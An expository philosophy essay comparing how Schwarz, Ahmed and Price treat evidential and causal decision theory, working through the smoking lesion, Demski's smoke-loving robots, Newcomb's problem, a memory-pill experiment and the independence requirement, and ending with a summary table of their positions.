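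Demski imagines robots whose beliefs and utilities are stored separately. A robot uses both to choose, but it has no beliefs about its utilities and can't learn about them by watching itself calculate. Demski adds this restriction to block the tickle defence. Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at 10. The others value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers and destroys them whether they smoke or not. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots know all this except which kind they are.

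Suppose the robots follow EDT, except that each occasionally smokes at random. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than the others, smoking would not be a sign of destruction, and all smoke-lovers would want to smoke. If they always smoked, smoking would be an almost certain sign of destruction, and they would want to abstain. They therefore settle at the frequency where smoking and abstaining have equal expected utility. With equal numbers of each kind of robot, smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as they would by chance. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being destroyed, and one that abstains has a 50% chance. The difference of 0.1, multiplied by 100, exactly offsets the pleasure of smoking. So smoke-lovers hardly ever smoke, although abstaining does not protect them. If they followed CDT, they would always smoke.

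Demski's example is close in structure to Smoking Lesion 2, since the agent doesn't know whether she has the desire that goes with the bad outcome. But in Demski's example, EDT's advice harms the agents who *do* have the desire. Their desire is also moderate, so they mostly suppress the behaviour that would reveal it, and little of the correlation remains. Schwarz's carriers always smoke, so the evidence stays strong. Demski admits that his robots are badly designed, but thinks they are not a bad model of one kind of ignorance humans have about their own values.

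Other texts come less close to giving such a case. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a short forum post, accepts the tickle defence but notes that smoking becomes evidence again if the agent can't introspect perfectly, without developing this into a case. In Sobel's popcorn problem, the agent is unaware of a signal that influences her choice, but she knows how much she wants popcorn.

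### Whose utilities should she use?

In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein objects to how Demski's robots apply EDT. A smoke-loving robot is uncertain which kind of robot it is when it works out the probabilities, but it always uses a smoke-lover's utilities. Treutlein thinks an agent who doesn't know her utilities should instead average over the ones she might have, weighted by how likely each is given the act.

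This would also change the verdict in Smoking Lesion 2. If she smokes, the probability that she is a carrier is about 0.81. Smoking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 for a carrier and 0 for a non-carrier. Her expected utility is therefore about 0.81 × 11, or 8.9, if she smokes and −1 if she abstains, so she should smoke.

But this result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. We could subtract 20 from all the carriers' utilities without changing any of their preferences. Smoking would then average −7.3, and abstaining would be better again. To apply Treutlein's proposal, we would have to know how a carrier's satisfaction compares with a non-carrier's, and we can't work that out from their preferences. EDT as Schwarz understands it avoids the problem by using the utilities the agent actually has.

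Treutlein also argues that this kind of ignorance can cause problems for CDT. In his example, the agent doesn't mind being killed. Smoke-lovers get 10 from smoking if they are about to be killed, but −90 if they survive, because smoking later makes them ill. The others get −100 from smoking whether or not they are killed, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. The hunter again kills only smoke-lovers. Under CDT, a smoke-lover who thinks she is equally likely to be of either kind has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 from smoking, so she abstains. Under EDT, she treats smoking as proof that she is a smoke-lover, which gives it an expected utility of 10, so she smokes.

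Another commenter defends CDT with a story about a magic sword that helps good people do heroic things and gives evil people a lifelong itch. Someone who is good but has no idea whether she is should be careful about picking it up. If she feels a warm glow at the thought of using it, she may infer that she is good, but then she has information that the original example rules out. The reply is reasonable, though it leaves CDT recommending an act that is in fact worse for her. Smoking Lesion 2 doesn't raise this difficulty for CDT, because smoking is better for both carriers and non-carriers, and the agent can know that without knowing which she is.

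## How does Schwarz's verdict compare with Ahmed's and Price's defences of the theory?

Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price both defend EDT and think it permits smoking, so they agree with Schwarz about what the smoker should do. They disagree with him about whether EDT can always reach that verdict, and with each other about how it does so.

### Ahmed's search for realistic cases

In chapter 4 of his book, Ahmed asks whether Newcomb problems could realistically arise, and whether EDT would then give obviously bad advice. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, he rejects most proposed examples, using the tickle defence against the medical ones. He accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, following a suggestion David Lewis made in 1979.

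Suppose two prisoners in separate cells can each take £1,000, and each receives £1,000,000 if and only if the *other* declines the £1,000. Neither can influence the other, so under CDT each should take the £1,000. But if they think alike, one prisoner's declining is a sign that the other will decline too. Suppose a prisoner's credence that the other declines is 0.6 if she declines herself and 0.4 if she doesn't. Declining has an evidential expected utility of 600,000 and taking the £1,000 has one of 401,000, so under EDT she should decline. Neither answer is obviously wrong, so Ahmed can admit that the case is realistic without admitting that it refutes EDT.

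Ahmed also favours taking one box in Newcomb's original problem. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells quotes him as seeing a "strong argument" for this in the fact that people who take one box end up richer. Wells replies with a case in which the million goes to people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happened to take one box and green-eyed people took both, the blue-eyed people would be richer, but only because of their eyes. Schwarz favours taking both boxes. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, his post on Ahmed's last chapter, he says that if he got only the smaller sum from an almost infallible predictor, he could not have done better, because the opaque box was empty.

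### The memory-pill case

Schwarz thinks Newcomb's problem is more realistic than Ahmed allows, because it doesn't require a reliable predictor, only an agent who *believes* that someone has predicted her choice. He says the subjects of a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky arguably believed this, though Ahmed disagrees. He also mentions Calvinists who believe in predestination and think that a good life might be a sign of salvation but could not cause it.

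He then describes an experiment that someone might actually run. You swallow a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter shows you a transparent box containing 10 dollars and an opaque box containing either 1,000 dollars or nothing. You may take the opaque box or both, and the money goes to your favourite charity. The experimenter tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, with the same information and the same pill. If you took only the opaque box then, he has put 1,000 dollars in it today, and otherwise he has left it empty. You have often seen him make this offer to other people, sometimes to the same person on successive days, and he has predicted their choices correctly, though those people could be paid actors. Schwarz thinks many subjects would have a credence above 0.8 that the experimenter was telling the truth.

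That would be more than enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. If p is your credence that the contents of the box match your choice, taking one box has an expected utility of 1,000p and taking both has 10 + 1,000(1 − p), so taking one box is better whenever p is above 0.505.

However, the amounts may need adjusting. The experimenter says you had the same information yesterday, but on the first day of such a series this would have to be false. So you might suspect that today is the first day and that your choice will determine what is in *tomorrow's* box. If your credence in this is above 0.01, CDT also recommends taking one box, because the expected gain for your charity tomorrow exceeds the 10 dollars you give up today.

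Putting 400 dollars in the transparent box would solve this problem. Suppose you have credence 0.8 in the experimenter's story and therefore at most 0.2 that today is the first day. Under CDT, the expected gain tomorrow is at most 200 dollars, so you should take both boxes. Under EDT, taking one box is worth at least 800 dollars today and taking both is worth at most 600, so you should take one.

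This case makes Newcomb's problem realistic, but it doesn't make the right answer any more obvious. EDT's advice is much more clearly bad in Smoking Lesion 2, but the agent's ignorance of her own desires is strange. Schwarz therefore has no single example that is both plainly realistic and plainly bad for EDT. He doesn't think he needs one, because he holds that EDT is in trouble if it gives clearly bad advice in any "coherently entertainable scenario".

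In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) quotes Horwich's 1985 argument that very unrealistic examples can't provide "authoritative intuitions". This is a good reason for caution when the strange part of an example affects our judgement. But in Smoking Lesion 2, our judgement depends on the ordinary thought that giving up cigarettes can't remove a gene. Schwarz's standard therefore seems right for this case, provided the case is coherent.

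### Price on the motive for abstaining

Price has defended EDT since his 1986 paper *Against Causal Decision Theory*. *Egan and Agents*, a paper about counterexamples to both EDT and causal decision theory, explains his early argument using an example from his 1991 paper on agency and causation. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. He learns that chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but that a bodily state that precedes them also makes people eat chocolate. *Egan and Agents* gives migraine a utility of −100 and chocolate a utility of 1. If the state always leads to migraine, and Coco's credence that he is in it is 0.9 given that he eats chocolate and 0.2 given that he doesn't, then eating has an expected utility of −89 and abstaining has −20.

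Price objects that 0.2 is the wrong figure for Coco. It comes from everyone who abstains, and many of those people had no craving. Coco would abstain to avoid evidence of an approaching migraine. His motive would provide "an alternative causal explanation of his decision to decline", so declining would not show that he lacked the bodily state. Price appeals to the principle that one should use all one's relevant evidence, including evidence about one's own reasons. Coco doesn't know how common the state is among people who abstain for *his* reason. Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and enjoy the chocolate.

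Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, make the stronger claim that people who give up smoking to lower their probability of cancer will have the gene just as often as smokers do, because the quitters' motive screens off smoking from the gene.

This is close to Ahmed's argument that abstaining because smoking is bad news gives the agent no evidence about whether she carries the gene. Both arguments fail in Smoking Lesion 2 because only non-carriers would ever give up smoking with that motive, so having the motive is evidence about the gene.

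### Causation from the agent's point of view

Price also has a more general defence, based on a theory of what causation is. According to *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse*, he holds that our rules for using the concept of causation come from our perspective as agents and our experience of manipulating events. The paper objects that this theory can't account for everything we say about causes, particularly what we say about individual events.

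Schwarz's post on chapter 4 mentions Price only once, in a parenthesis about *Agency and causal asymmetry* (1992). According to Schwarz, Price claims that anyone who thinks the contents of the opaque box depend *evidentially* on her choice must also think they depend on it *causally*. If so, we can't clearly understand the usual description of Newcomb's problem, because it rules out causal dependence. Schwarz contrasts this with his own view but doesn't argue against it.

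In the 2011 paper, Price develops the idea by comparing it with chance. He describes a bet on a fair coin that pays 100 dollars if you correctly call heads and 50 if you correctly call tails. A trustworthy clairvoyant tells you that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when you bet. Calling heads is worth 50 dollars and calling tails 25 if you go by the coin's chances, but heads is worth 1 dollar and tails 49.50 if you use the clairvoyant's information.

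Lewis thought people should normally match their credences to the known chances, but that evidence from something like a crystal ball would override those chances. Price argues that this is hard to reconcile with Lewis's version of CDT. When the agent can also decline to bet, the clairvoyant's information concerns only what happens *if* she bets, and Lewis's theory then seems to recommend betting on heads.

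Price proposes that causal beliefs should guide an agent's conditional credences much as beliefs about chance guide her other credences. He defines B as causally dependent on A if and only if an expert agent would take Cr(B/A) to differ from Cr(B) when calculating the evidential expected utility of bringing about A. The expert must judge the evidence from the position of someone deciding whether to do A.

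This allows Price to treat the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem differently. He says it would "add idiocy to irrationality" to claim that a smoker could cause herself to lack the gene. If she thinks her choice is evidence about the gene, she has misjudged her evidence. But if the predictor's success survives deliberation, Price thinks we can either say that the choice affects the earlier prediction, in which case CDT recommends taking one box, or keep the ordinary meaning of "cause" and accept that CDT sometimes gives bad advice. He recommends taking one box either way.

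Price's view of Newcomb's problem seems to have changed. Wells lists the 1986 paper among attempts to reconcile EDT with taking both boxes. Price cites his papers of 1991 and 1993 for the view that causal reasoning recommends one box whenever evidential reasoning really does. By 2011 he favoured taking one box in the strongest version of the problem and both boxes in more realistic versions, and in 2018 he and Liu defended taking one box in the classic case. He may have kept his basic principle, that people should follow the evidence they have as agents, and changed his mind about whether the correlation with the prediction survives deliberation.

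### Random choices and the independence requirement

To decide which correlations matter, Price asks what would happen if a random device made the choice. If it assigned some people to smoke and others to abstain, the gene would be equally common in both groups, so an agent should not treat smoking as evidence of the gene. If the device assigned people to take one box or both, a seer who could foresee its output would still make the one-box group richer. A predictor who relied on people's psychology would fail to predict the choices, and Price would then take both boxes.

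This test gives the right answer in Smoking Lesion 2. Cancer would be equally common among people the device assigned to smoke and people it assigned to abstain, so EDT would recommend smoking, as CDT does. With this test, EDT also seems to recommend taking both boxes in the memory-pill case, because yesterday's choice would not predict the result of today's coin toss. For the same reason, it seems to recommend taking the £1,000 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Price's version of EDT would then agree with Schwarz's CDT in the one kind of realistic case where Ahmed thinks EDT and CDT disagree.

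But most agents don't choose at random, so Price has to explain why they may use the credences they would have if they did. He answers that "deliberation crowds out prediction", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose a genetic test shows that a woman has the gene, and someone therefore predicts that she will smoke. She can make the prediction false by deciding not to. Price concludes that while she deliberates, she can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could in principle learn beforehand. He admits that some correlations might involve facts she could never learn in advance. If such a correlation survived deliberation, he would count it as causal.

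This argument doesn't fully justify the random-choice test. A carrier in Smoking Lesion 2 could refuse to smoke to defy the test result, but her desire is overwhelming, so the prediction would still be good. Also, the agent in that case hasn't had a genetic test, and being able to have one doesn't tell her what to believe before she knows the result.

Price's conclusion resembles the independence requirement, the claim that people should not treat their acts as evidence about the past while deliberating. If the requirement were correct, EDT would recommend smoking in the smoking lesion and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed examines several arguments for the requirement in the last chapter of his book and rejects them all. Schwarz agrees that the requirement is "implausible and unmotivated".

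The best argument Ahmed finds concerns a gambling addict. She knows that she has often given in to temptation, which is evidence that she will do so again but not a reason to. The argument assumes that when she deliberates, asking what she *will* do is equivalent to asking what she *should* do. Since her past is irrelevant to what she should do, it must also be irrelevant to what she will do. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be unaffected by evidence about her past.

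Schwarz is unsure about this reply but thinks the argument fails anyway. At the start of deliberation, the addict can reasonably use her past to predict what she will do. Even at the end, the two questions can have different answers if she doubts that she is rational. He adds that decision theory needs only *hypotheses* about the past. If someone is unsure what she will choose in Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis that a reliable predictor expects her to take one box makes it likely that she will, even though it gives her no reason to do so.

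Price needs a narrower claim than the full independence requirement, because in the strongest version of Newcomb's problem he wants the agent's choice to be evidence about a past prediction. The narrower claim, which he traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is that agents should treat their free acts as probabilistically independent of everything except the acts' effects. For Price, those effects could include past events.

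Schwarz's point about hypotheses applies to the narrower claim too. If the agent in Smoking Lesion 2 thinks carriers are more likely to smoke, smoking must also be evidence that she is a carrier. Price could deny that, while she deliberates, she has any credence about what she will do. But Schwarz thinks people notice which option they are inclined to choose, and it is hard to see why deliberating should make them forget what they believe about carriers.

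### Why we reason forward from a choice

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz gives his own account of why people seem to treat their choices as uncaused. In his example, Jack can go to town by bus for £2 or by chauffeured limousine for £2,000. Jack would take the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but this is no reason for him to take it. When we evaluate his options, we consider what would follow from each choice and ignore what would have led to it. Schwarz finds this puzzling because we know that choices have causes.

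He explains it by describing how one might design a robot. The robot chooses among basic commands, and its database records what each command is likely to bring about. The database needn't include what would have caused the robot to choose a command. If it did, the robot might choose an act merely because that act was correlated with a more attractive past, which the robot can't change. So it is useful for the robot to represent its choices as interventions from outside the causal order, although they are not. Schwarz suspects that human beings work in roughly this way and that we may have to "play along with the fiction".

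Schwarz's proposal concerns how the robot evaluates hypothetical choices. The robot can still have ordinary beliefs about how robots like it behave, so it need not satisfy the independence requirement that he rejects, even though it may appear to. In the smoking case, an agent could therefore believe that smoking is a sign of the gene but ignore this when she compares her options, as CDT recommends. Price instead wants to remove the correlation from the credences that the agent uses under EDT.

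The design argument also bears on Price and Liu's challenge to defenders of CDT. They adapt an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which a man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. Suppose saying the word costs him twopence. If defenders of CDT say that the word doesn't affect the contents because causes can't come after their effects, they must explain why a rational person should care about that rule. If they instead define causation by what it is rational to do, they can't use it to show that paying the twopence is irrational.

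Schwarz shares some of this worry. In his opening post on Ahmed's book, he finds it mysterious how a primitive relation of causation could guide deliberation. He prefers to state CDT in terms of what would be the case if one acted differently, but Price and Liu apply the same challenge to such claims. The robot example suggests an answer, since a designer has practical grounds for making the robot reason forward.

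This answer works better for smoking than for Newcomb's problem. A designer would gain nothing by building a robot that gave up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of a fault it already had or lacked. But if a predictor was going to inspect the robot before filling the box, the designer could bring about the million by building a robot that took only one box. This doesn't show that the robot should leave the £1,000 behind once the box has been filled, but it makes the practical case for forward reasoning weaker in Newcomb's problem.

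The table sets out the three positions, with a blank where the texts don't settle the matter.

| | Schwarz | Ahmed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Smoke; EDT can wrongly advise against it | Smoke; EDT permits it | Smoke; EDT permits it |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box if the predictor could foresee even a random choice; otherwise take both |
| Must a rational agent know her own desires? | No | Yes, in order to apply decision theory | |
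| Independence requirement | Rejects it | Rejects it | Accepts a narrower version that exempts an act's effects, even past ones |
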